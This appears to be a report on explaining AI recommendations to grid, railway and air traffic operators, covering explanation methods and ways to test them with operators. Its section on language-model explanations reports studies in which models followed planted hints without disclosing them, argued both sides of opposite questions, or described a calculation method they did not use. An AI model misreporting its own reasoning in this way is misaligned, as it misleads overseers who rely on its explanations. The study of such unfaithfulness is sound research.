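A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one. With a decision tree, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a large set of situations, from records or simulations.
2. Run the complex model on each and store its output.
3. Train a small tree to reproduce those outputs. The tree learns what the model does, whether or not the model is right.
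4. Compare the two on situations the tree has not seen.

If the complex model makes a series of decisions, developers should also let the tree control the simulation for a while, record what the complex model would have done in the situations that arise, and retrain the tree with those records. Otherwise a small early mistake can lead to situations absent from the tree's training data.

The operator sees a short path through a decision tree, such as "load above 100 per cent, wind rising, coupler available: open coupler". Following the path takes almost no computing time. Developers can use the same technique for forecasts, such as predictions of flight delays.

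Fidelity, how closely the tree matches the original model, is usually lowest in rare cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded recommendations come from storms, in which the model switched to a different strategy. A tree with no branch for storms can have 98 per cent fidelity by matching the other 980, yet be wrong in every storm. Training tends to produce such a tree, because a small tree has few branches and matches more recommendations by using them for common situations. But operators are most likely to need an explanation when conditions are unusual.

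A simple safeguard is to run both models on the current case and withhold the tree's explanation if their outputs differ. Even when the outputs match, the models may reach them differently. For example, the tree might use the backup meter where the original uses the main one.

Some surrogates cover only one case. LIME, a widely used method, slightly alters the current inputs many times, runs the original model on each version and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the current inputs. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, presents it as a way to explain individual predictions. LIME doesn't have to fit rare storms and ordinary days into one tree, but it needs many model runs, and altering inputs separately can create impossible combinations, as with Shapley values.

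### Explaining reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions for their long-term consequences, so a list of current inputs leaves out much of the reason for a choice. For example, the agent may open a coupler now to keep the battery charged for the evening. The following methods show more of the agent's goals or predictions.

#### Reward decomposition

A Q-value compresses all the predicted future rewards into one number. Reward decomposition keeps separate numbers for different types of reward, which add up to the total:

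Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over reward types c

Developers have to define the types of reward and train the agent with them. One network can calculate the values for all the types, with a separate output for each. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a check on a driving task, learning was comparable to learning without decomposition. Once the agent is in service, the separate values are available as soon as it makes a choice.

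An invented comparison for the grid assistant might look like this. Higher numbers are better.

| Reward type | Open coupler | Use battery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining overload | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Battery charge used | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Switching work | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Load on neighbouring lines | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−9** | **+4** |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of comparison and a more compact version, the "minimal sufficient explanation", which keeps only enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2, so the overload advantage of 4 is enough by itself, and the operator could read "Coupler preferred: it relieves line 214 more, which outweighs the extra switching and the load on line 208." The message leaves out the raw numbers because they are in the units of the reward function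 and mean little to her.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people without AI training. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its next attack at 14 points, and then described how it worked. People who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

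The effect on predictions was much less clear. Accuracy varied with the situation and did not improve over the session. At three of the decision points, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those with none predicted best. The combined display also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. Participants usually had eight minutes for each decision, and 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time were in the group with both displays. This suggests that both displays together may be a poor choice for a dispatcher with 90 seconds, although the participants were game players rather than dispatchers.

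The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces, although it never attacked them when it had another choice. During training it had sometimes acted at random to explore, and its predictions still included the consequences of those actions. Eight participants noticed the flaw, all of whom had seen the bars. A developer would welcome the discovery, but an operator might mistake the same bar for a real danger.

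#### Temporal Policy Decomposition

Reward bars do not show when anything will happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, add the missing time dimension by predicting an "expected future outcome" for each step:

O_h(s, a) = expected outcome h steps ahead, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy

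If the outcome is an event, such as an overload, the result is the probability that the event happens at that step. The method trains extra predictors during or after the agent's own training. When someone requests an explanation, it runs the predictors and solves a small set of equations. Because the predictors also cover actions the agent did not choose, the display can compare two options over time.

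The demonstration used a simulated taxi with limited fuel and a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the chart showed a likely pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. The charts revealed a threshold in the agent's strategy. For the grid assistant, a similar chart might show a 2 per cent chance that line 208 is overloaded at 14:10 and a 9 per cent chance at 14:20.

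Ruggeri and colleagues judged the predictions accurate after comparing them with exact values. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every type of event, but the largest individual errors in the probability of running out of fuel averaged 0.17 for actions the agent chose and 0.34 for other actions. The errors were mainly underestimates, which is dangerous when the event is an accident. No people took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether the charts are useful.

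The forecast assumes that the agent makes all the later decisions too, which may not be true in an advisory system. If an operator accepts the first action and then takes over, the predicted sequence no longer applies.

In a related method, Towers, Du and colleagues modified the agent's own future reward estimator to predict each of the next *N* rewards instead of only their sum (*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, 2024).

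#### Running a simulator instead

A simulator uses a model of the network to predict the effects of a proposed action. Its inputs are the current state, the action and assumptions about later events, and it shows the operator the predicted loads, delays or aircraft positions.

Reward decomposition helps show what the agent was trying to achieve, and Temporal Policy Decomposition helps show what it predicts. A simulator can contradict both by showing an overload that the agent did not predict. If the company already has an accurate simulator, that is therefore the better first choice for deciding whether to accept a single recommendation.

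Ruggeri and colleagues point out two weaknesses in simulations that rely on a *learned* model of the environment. Small errors accumulate at each step, and a limited number of runs covers only some of the possible futures. Accumulated error is less serious for a grid, where engineers know the equations for power flow, but limited coverage remains a problem wherever weather, passengers or equipment failures matter. If a dangerous outcome occurs in one future out of 50, a preview with 20 independent runs will miss it about two-thirds of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires roughly 150 runs. A control room can do these runs in parallel, but the display should state how many were completed.

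Mussi and colleagues describe open simulators in which developers can train agents: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. An agent may learn to exploit a flaw in its training simulator, and a preview run in the same simulator will have the same flaw and show the agent's action working. Where possible, previews should therefore also use the company's operational simulator rather than the training simulator.

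### Models that people can read directly

Instead of explaining an opaque model, a company can use one that people can follow. Wala's examples include if-then rules, small decision trees, linear regression and *generalised additive models*. An additive model calculates a separate curve for each input and adds the results:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In Wala's water-supply example, such a model predicts demand from temperature, time of day and past use. The operator could see how much each input contributed to the prediction. This explanation would need no extra computing and would match the model exactly, because it is the calculation itself.

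These models can still mislead. A tree with hundreds of branches is no longer readable, and credit can be divided arbitrarily between correlated inputs here too. A simple additive model also cannot represent problems that make each other worse. In the earlier delay forecast, it would add A's 3 minutes and B's 1 minute to the starting value of 2 and predict 6 minutes instead of 10. Developers can add a term for the pair, but each added term makes the model harder to follow.

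Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Mussi and colleagues accept that there is often a trade-off and give it as one reason for the interest in explaining opaque models afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the trade-off as a general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that simpler models often do as well when the data consist of meaningful variables, and that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model.

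Some evidence suggests that readable models can predict about as well as opaque ones. Wala cites a comparison by Zschech and colleagues of five additive models with four opaque models, ordinary decision trees and linear regression. The additive models performed best on five of twelve datasets, and the differences were tiny. Wala still considers readable models generally weaker on highly complex tasks, and performance in predicting from tables of data is weak evidence of how well a model would choose a long sequence of switching operations.

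Whether to use a readable or an opaque model probably depends on the job. For forecasting water demand or train delays, a company should train both kinds and compare them on its own data, including data from rare conditions. If the readable model is nearly as good, the case for the opaque one is weak. For searching through thousands of possible switching plans, the opaque model may have an advantage. The company can then use it to generate a plan and check the result with readable rules and a simulator. Wala also prefers readable models for legal reasons, but Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not require any particular kind of model.

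### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn technical output into fluent sentences. How far an operator can rely on them depends mostly on the model's input.

If a language model receives checked results, such as the simulator's predicted loads and the list of unavailable equipment, it only has to reword them. It may leave out a warning or change a number, but ordinary software can compare the figures in the text with the originals. If the model receives only another system's inputs and recommendation, it has no information about how that system reached its answer, so any reasons it gives are guesses, even if they sound like an experienced engineer's.

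A language model that makes the recommendation itself can also write out its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether such reasoning was complete by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not necessarily a complete one. In a control room, the hint could be a remark in the shift log such as "we usually open Eastfield". The model might follow the remark but justify the choice entirely from line loads.

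Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

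The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. Anthropic counted only cases in which researchers knew that something had influenced the answer, while most ordinary questions contain no such influence for the model to leave out. The low rate on ordinary questions therefore does not mean that the model will disclose an influence when there is one.

A model asked afterwards to explain its answer can also describe a method it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

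These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, so a buyer needs test results for the model being offered. When there are only minutes to decide, a fixed template filled with checked figures is safer and faster to read, because the deadline and the warning are always in the same place. A language model is more useful for answering follow-up questions when there is time, or for drafting the report afterwards.

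### Matching the method to the task

The time windows below are design judgements that experiments have not established. They combine the time each method needs with the time an operator needs to read the result. "Prepared" means that the system calculates the explanation together with the recommendation.

| Method | Most suitable task | Decision window | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator preview | Accepting or comparing actions | About a minute or more, if prepared | Wrong inputs, or the same flaws as the AI's training simulator |
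| Rerun with a backup reading | Checking a doubtful measurement | About a minute or more, if prepared | The backup may be wrong too |
| Directly interpretable model | Forecasts and simple recommendations | About a minute or more | Too many terms or branches to follow |
| Reward decomposition, compact version | Comparing two actions | A few minutes | Predictions distorted by training |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | Supervising automatic action | Several minutes, if prepared | Large errors in individual cases |
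| Full counterfactual search | Looking for another remedy | Ten minutes or more | Changes that are impossible in practice |
| Shapley values | Investigating a suspicious forecast | Ten minutes or more, or afterwards | Correlated inputs, and shares mistaken for effects |
| Surrogate decision tree | Learning how the system usually behaves | Training, before the shift | Low fidelity in rare cases |
| Gradient saliency | Finding faults in a model | Development, or after an incident | Sensitivity mistaken for a reason |
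| Language model rewording checked results | Follow-up questions and reports | Several minutes, or afterwards | Omitted warnings and invented reasons |

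## How to test whether explanations help

An explanation can match the AI's calculation exactly, appear within a second and still lead an operator to accept bad advice. Studying the method that generates the explanations can't rule this out, so a company has to test them on the operators who will use them. Control rooms have few operators to spare, so it makes sense to start with checks that don't require any operators.

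| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical checks | Whether explanations match the model, stay steady and arrive on time | Whether anyone understands them |
| Comprehension tests | Whether operators draw the right conclusions from them | Whether operators would use them under pressure |
| Simulator trials | Whether they change decisions, including when the AI is wrong | Whether real events resemble the simulated ones |
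| Trials without authority | How often the AI is right on live data | What would have happened if operators had followed it |
| Monitoring in service | Whether decisions get better or worse over months | Why they changed |

A company should fix the problems one test reveals before it pays for the next. For example, if explanations arrive after the deadline for a decision, operators will learn nothing useful from spending a week with them in a simulator.

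### Technical checks

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the AI system computed, and each kind of explanation needs its own measure.

- For a surrogate model, it is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the original. Testers should report storms and other rare conditions separately.
- For a counterfactual, it is the share of stated changes that reverse the output when someone makes them and reruns the model.
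- For feature attribution, testers alter the inputs with the largest shares and check that the output moves more than it does when they alter inputs picked at random. Altering inputs one at a time can create impossible cases here too.

A stricter check uses a model whose workings the tester knows. The tester could build a version of the grid assistant that reads only the main meter on line 214, then count how often its explanations wrongly cite the backup meter. This is one way to check whether explanations meet EASA's requirement that they be valid.

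Stability is how little the output changes when the inputs change slightly. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, developed measures of it for reinforcement-learning agents that relieve overloaded power lines. Their test software alters the measurements the AI receives but not the simulated grid itself. One version imitates ordinary faults by setting a randomly chosen measurement to zero, as if the meter had failed, or multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average. Another version imitates an attacker who changes readings by up to 10 per cent, a change that earlier research suggested the grid's own error checks would miss.

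The simplest measure counts how often the altered data change the AI's recommendation. Some changes matter less than others, so Tjhay and colleagues also score how alike two recommendations are:

similarity = (overlap in switching steps + overlap in substations) / 2

Suppose the original plan moves two lines at the Eastfield substation, and the new plan moves one of them and one different line there. Half the steps match and the substation is the same, so the similarity is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A plan for a different substation would score 0.

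They also calculate, for each measurement, how often disturbing it changes the recommendation. This would help the display's designers, because an operator should be able to check the measurements that change the recommendation most often.

These measures concern recommendations, but testers can apply the same procedure to explanations. Suppose they change the inputs 200 times, each time within the accuracy of the meters. The recommendation stays the same in 180 cases, and the main reason also stays the same in 171 of those, so the explanation is stable in 95 per cent of them. The 20 cases in which the recommendation changed are also worth examining, because they show that the decision was close. Stability is worth little without fidelity, though, because a display that always gave "high load" as the reason would be perfectly stable even when the recommendation had a different main reason.

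Worst-case delay is the longest time between the data arriving and the complete explanation appearing on the operator's screen. Testers should measure it on the control room's own computers, during a flood of alarms, with several people requesting details at once. As with decision windows, an average can hide the most important cases.

The longest delay seen in a test may not be the longest possible. If explanations arrive on time in all 300 runs of a test, the true rate of late explanations could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The operator therefore still needs to be told when no explanation will arrive in time.

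### Comprehension tests

Comprehension is an operator's ability to draw correct conclusions from an explanation, and testers can measure it with questions that have right answers. An operator sees a screenshot of an alert for as long as she would have in service, then answers questions such as these:

- What will happen to line 208 if you accept?
- Which fact would make this advice wrong?
- Would the assistant still recommend the coupler if the wind dropped?

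The last question is the hardest, because the operator has to predict what the AI would do in a case she has not seen. A second group of operators should answer the same questions after seeing only the recommendation, without the explanation. If both groups score 80 per cent, the operators probably knew the answers from experience and the explanation taught them nothing.

These tests take an hour at a desk and catch misleading wording early. A question about the hour-old fog report might have revealed its ambiguity before the RoboLeader experiment began. The people tested should not be experts who helped design the explanation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such experts can vastly overestimate how well they understand it.

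A desk test can show whether an operator understands an explanation, but not what she will do with two telephones ringing, when she may never look at it.

### Simulator trials with qualified operators

A simulator lets testers create an emergency, control whether the AI's advice is right, and watch what happens without risk to anyone. The main things to measure are situation awareness, workload, decision time and appropriate reliance.

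The usual measure of situation awareness is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The trainer freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks her screens. She then answers questions about what is happening (which line is closest to its limit?), what it means (which equipment failure would now be most serious?) and what will happen next (will line 208 pass 90 per cent within ten minutes?). The trainer compares her answers with the simulator's data and scores the three kinds of question separately.

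Questions asked while the screens are blank test the operator's memory. She does not need to memorise a figure that is always on display, so the questions should cover things she has to keep in her head. An exercise that stops halfway cannot measure decision time, so the trial needs separate runs for that.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire. After an exercise, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her performance, and researchers often average the six ratings. It measures only her perceived workload, so testers have to time how long she takes separately.

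Decision time runs from when the alert appears to when the operator answers. Testers should report how many answers came after the deadline and count unanswered alerts as failures. If they leave unanswered alerts out, the average will look better the more often operators run out of time.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It takes two figures:

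right advice accepted ÷ all right advice

wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice

A single rate of agreement with the AI would mix them together. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers who worked on early expert systems already wanted to know how far people relied on the explanations when making decisions.

Some aspects of a decision, such as whether an operator planned far enough ahead, need expert judgement. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the exam for trainee British controllers to test AI agents. They keep the exam exercises hidden from the agents, and instructors must justify each grade in writing. To check whether instructors agree, at least seven independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The exam tests how well AI controls traffic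 rather than how well it explains its decisions, but an explanation trial can use the same precautions, and its instructors should not know which operators saw explanations.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a related simulator that lets qualified controllers question an AI agent, intervene in what it is doing and replay the run. Replays are useful after an explanation trial because the operator can point to the moment she became suspicious, or to a line of the explanation she never read.

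### A test of 100 cases

A trial has to count acceptances of wrong advice separately from rejections of right advice. Suppose operators in a simulator handle 100 cases with the grid assistant's recommendations alone, and 100 equally difficult cases with recommendations and explanations. The AI is right in 85 cases in each set. The penalty for accepting wrong advice is ten points, because it may overload another line, and the penalty for rejecting right advice is one.

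| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 74 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 9 | 6 |
| **Correct choices** | **83** | **86** |
| **Total cost** | **(6 × 10) + 11 = 71** | **(9 × 10) + 5 = 95** |

With explanations, operators caught only six of the AI's 15 errors instead of nine, and the total cost rose by a third. A supplier could still truthfully report that explanations raised correct choices from 83 to 86. If operators had accepted everything the AI recommended, they would have been correct 85 times, which is more often than without explanations, but at a cost of 150.

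The explanations did not help operators tell good advice from bad. They accepted more of both, 89 recommendations instead of 80. Psychologists separate these two effects with a measure called *d′* ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a higher *d′* means operators are better at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, operators accepted 87 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice, for a *d′* of 1.38. With explanations, they accepted 94 and 60 per cent, for a *d′* of 1.31. The explanations mainly persuaded operators to accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

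Whether that is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the AI is wrong. If accepting wrong advice did less than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the explanations would reduce the total harm. They would also reduce it if a better model made only two errors in 100 cases and operators kept accepting the same shares of right and wrong advice. The total harm would then be about 21 without explanations and 18 with them. The break-even point is an error rate of roughly 3 per cent. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the explanations, because people tend to check less carefully as errors become rarer.

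Real experiments have found something similar. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones, but people and AI together still did better than the AI alone.

Fifteen errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. If operators catch nine of them, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 80 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent takes about 100 wrong recommendations in each condition. If the AI is wrong 15 per cent of the time, it takes around 650 ordinary cases to collect that many, so researchers have to plant errors in most trials.

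Like many published experiments, the table has the weakness of counting every rejection of wrong advice as correct. In the time-pressure experiments, people who rejected poor advice did not clearly score better, so a trial should also record what operators did instead of following the advice.

### Why satisfaction and stated trust are weak evidence

Questionnaires are cheap, and suppliers like to quote them, but they can show trust rising even as decisions become more expensive. In the invented trial, operators might well report more trust in the assistant with explanations, since they accepted more of its advice.

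Some of the best ratings from real control-room staff come from a test of TenneT's GridOptions. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks while the researchers noted who needed help. Three of the operators then did freer tasks and rated workload and usability on scales from 0 to 100.

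| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |

The task scores are good evidence that operators can navigate the tool. All eight finished, four without any difficulty. The workload score is much less informative. A score of zero probably means that the sessions were easy, and two of the three operators who gave it had been chosen for their excellent results in the tasks. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might have produced different results, and that the test included no case in which the AI gave a poorer solution. The scores therefore don't show whether an operator would notice a bad strategy.

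Smaller evaluations provide even weaker evidence. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) presents a conversational tool that explains forecasts of energy consumption. Three experts tried it and another interface, and rated statements such as "I understand how this system operates." All three preferred the same interface, which the paper describes as meaningful initial evidence. But people who feel they understand a forecast may still misread it, and the order in which the experts tried the interfaces may have influenced their preference.

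The wording of an explanation can also distort people's opinion of the AI. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 60-participant study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the system performed.

A high rating from operators is not enough to approve a design. A low rating is still a good reason to change one, because operators will probably stop reading an explanation that irritates them. Testers should use the trial to find out what irritated them.

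### Running the AI without authority

Simulated cases are based on what their designers think might happen. Before relying on an AI system, a company can also connect it to live data and record what it would recommend while operators work as before. Engineers often call this "shadow mode".

A shadow trial shows how often the AI is right on real data, how often it raises false alarms, and how long explanations take when the network is busy. Testers can also check the facts in each explanation afterwards. If an explanation relied on a meter that later proved faulty, they can see whether the display would have warned anyone.

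The trial can show how explanations affect operators' decisions only if operators see the advice, but then they may follow it, which gives the AI influence over the network. One solution is to hide the advice from the operators on shift and show it to a second, off-duty operator with the same data and time limit. She decides about real events, but her choices don't affect the network.

If the operator on duty in a shadow trial doesn't do what the AI proposed, nobody knows what the proposal would have led to. Testers have to simulate the outcome, and any flaws in the simulator can distort their results. Shadow trials also tend to miss rare events. A two-month trial has only about a 15 per cent chance of including an event that happens once a year on average.

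### Monitoring in service

Once operators are using the advice, the company should keep measuring how often they accept it, how long they take to decide, how many alerts go unanswered and how often anyone opens the detailed explanation. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes both continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour and operators' feedback on the help they receive.

If the share of AI recommendations that operators accept rises from 80 to 95 per cent in six months, the AI may have improved, or operators may have stopped checking its advice. To find out which, the company can include a few wrong recommendations in operators' regular simulator training and see whether they catch as many as before. It should never plant errors in the live system.

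Monitoring usually has no comparison group, because all operators receive the same explanations at once. A company with several control rooms can create one by introducing the explanations in a single room a few months before the others. Better results in that room would still be uncertain evidence that the explanations help, since the rooms may differ in other ways.

### AI4REALNET's indicators and test environments

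AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, produced both the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues and the robustness measures for grid agents. Grid and railway companies take part in the project. It began in October 2023 with a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation on the project's software by its coordinator, Bessa.

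*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, says the AI4REALNET project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for its evaluation. They cover technical qualities such as reliability and efficiency, as well as trust, usability and how well people and AI work together. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the tests into two validation campaigns.

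The tests use the same three open simulators in which developers train agents. The project has extended them with new scenarios and indicators:

- **Grid2Op** (power grids): in the project's congestion case, a dispatcher checks the network every five minutes, receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and can accept it, ask for more information or look for another action.
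- **Flatland** (railways): trains compete for the same tracks, so testers can break down a train and see how the AI reroutes the others.
- **BlueSky** (air traffic): the project's work here includes the division of airspace into sectors.

A separate interface, InteractiveAI, connects people to the simulators. It shows the state of the network, warnings, a history of events and the AI's suggestions. AI4REALNET plans to use it to measure workload, trust and user experience. The project's code collection, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, also includes software that estimates stress and mental performance from physiological data while a person works. This would avoid interrupting the person with a questionnaire, but a raised heart rate cannot show whether they understood an explanation.

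To assess recovery, Tjhay and colleagues measure how far an agent's performance falls after a disturbance, how long it takes to reach its lowest point and how much it regains. Other indicators measure how long the agent keeps the grid running and how much it achieves per action, since an agent that is performing poorly may still avoid a blackout by switching more equipment than necessary. All of these indicators measure only the AI, so two assistants that gave the same advice would score the same even if one gave excellent explanations and the other gave none.

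The published results do not fill that gap. In May 2026, CORDIS's list of the project's public documents, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, included the test protocols but no results from either campaign. It also included the robustness work and the GridOptions evaluation. The GridOptions evaluation involved real operators, but it did not test bad advice or include a comparison condition without explanations. The project planned software releases for September 2026 and March 2027.

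If researchers compared two equally good displays on all 62 indicators at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about three indicators would show a significant difference by chance. The campaigns' results will be much more convincing if the project has named a few decisive indicators beforehand.

### How often researchers test explanations on real operators

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had titles or abstracts suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. The team read those, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

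The true figure is almost certainly higher. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the word "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold increase would bring the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. Another review found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, which many control-room advisers depend on.

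Few of the participants in these tests resemble a dispatcher. Many of the 128 papers recruited students, some relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not give the number of participants. Some only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies with human participants, 81 of which had fewer than 100. Only 57 reported how much participants knew about the subject, and 35 of those used experts in it. These experts might be doctors or engineers rather than people who work in a control room.

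Experts and amateurs can react differently to the same explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that people recruited online may not behave like real users, and recommends repeating studies with different groups. So the published research a supplier cites will rarely replace a trial with the network company's own operators.

### An assessor's checklist

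An assessor who reviews a supplier's evidence, or plans a trial for a network company, should look for the following:

- **Planted AI errors.** The wrong advice should come from several causes, such as a faulty meter, old data, a maintenance crew the AI does not know about, and a plan that overloads a neighbouring line. Some cases should combine right advice with a wrong explanation. Frequent errors make operators suspicious, so a few sessions should contain errors only as often as the company expects them in service.
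- **Peak workload.** Operators should receive the advice during telephone calls, other alarms and the end of a night shift, with the shortest decision windows the company has recorded. A quiet afternoon shows how the explanation works when operators need it least.
- **Rare events.** Someone other than the supplier should choose storms, multiple failures and lost data feeds from incident records, and add some events that have never happened. The report should describe these cases one by one.
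- **A control group without explanations.** It should see the same recommendations on the same screen. If there are only eight operators, all of them can work in both conditions with different but equally difficult cases, half starting with explanations and half without.
- **Thresholds fixed in advance.** The company might require that operators catch at least as many errors with explanations as without them, and answer 95 per cent of alerts in time. It should also write down how much worse it considers accepting an error than rejecting good advice. In the test of 100 cases, anyone free to choose that figure afterwards could have made either display the winner.
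- **Retesting after model updates.** Technical checks are cheap enough to repeat after every update. New wording calls for another comprehension test, and a model that makes different kinds of errors calls for another simulator trial. Some of the cases should be new each time, because operators remember the old ones.

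## Explanations in air traffic control

An air traffic controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. In the airspace between airports, two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The controller resolves the conflict by issuing clearances, which tell a pilot to turn, climb, descend, change speed or fly straight to a later point on the route. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the people in this system, from flight planners to controllers, are ultimately responsible for safety. A controller who passes on bad advice from an AI system is therefore accountable for it.

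Small corrections work only if they come early. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. If the controller turns it by 10 degrees eight minutes before a conflict, it will be about 10 miles to the side of its old path when the two aircraft would have met. With two minutes left, the same turn moves it only 2.6 miles, so the controller needs a sharper turn or a change of altitude. A controller who spends time reading an explanation may therefore lose the chance to use a smaller correction.

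### A conflict tool that did not explain its model

TAPAS, a European research project, tested two AI tools with staff of ENAIRE, the company that runs Spain's air traffic control. Valle, Lema and colleagues report both trials in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. Each trial lasted three days and compared TAPAS's own three levels of automation, which differ from EASA's. At levels 1 and 2, a person initiates every action, with more help from the system at level 2. At level 3, the system acts and the person monitors it.

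The conflict tool projected each aircraft's path ten minutes ahead and recalculated every 30 seconds. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning on a year of traffic from Barcelona's sectors. The trial simulated two high-altitude Madrid sectors, one at a time, using recorded traffic from three summer days in 2019. Controllers used the same software as Spanish control centres, and someone played the pilots. The controllers worked without a planner controller, who normally supports the controller talking to the pilots.

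The tool showed controllers the model's predictions, which is transparency in the sense used here, but did not explain how the model chose a clearance. For each conflict, one table gave the aircraft and their altitudes, the time and distance of their closest approach, and any earlier clearance that had caused the conflict. Red bars showed how severe the conflict was. A second table ranked the possible clearances for each flight by how likely they were to work.

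Controllers understood the tool quickly and said they needed little or no extra training. They doubted that they needed all the columns, though, and mainly wanted:

- the identity of the flights in conflict;
- the time left before the conflict;
- the distance between the aircraft at their closest point;
- the best solution;
- the place or time at which the diverted flight should return to its flight plan.

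An alert with those five items could be very short (the details here are invented):

> **Flights 318 and 742: 3.1 miles apart in 6 minutes.** Turn 318 right 10 degrees. Back on its flight plan at 14:20.

The return to the flight plan is easy to overlook. A turn solves the conflict but leaves the aircraft flying in the wrong direction, and the controller has to remember to correct that while handling other flights. Valle and colleagues write that a solution may reduce trust if it is incomplete, for example if it leaves out this return. Controllers also wanted solutions to follow basic rules, such as not exceeding an aircraft's maximum altitude.

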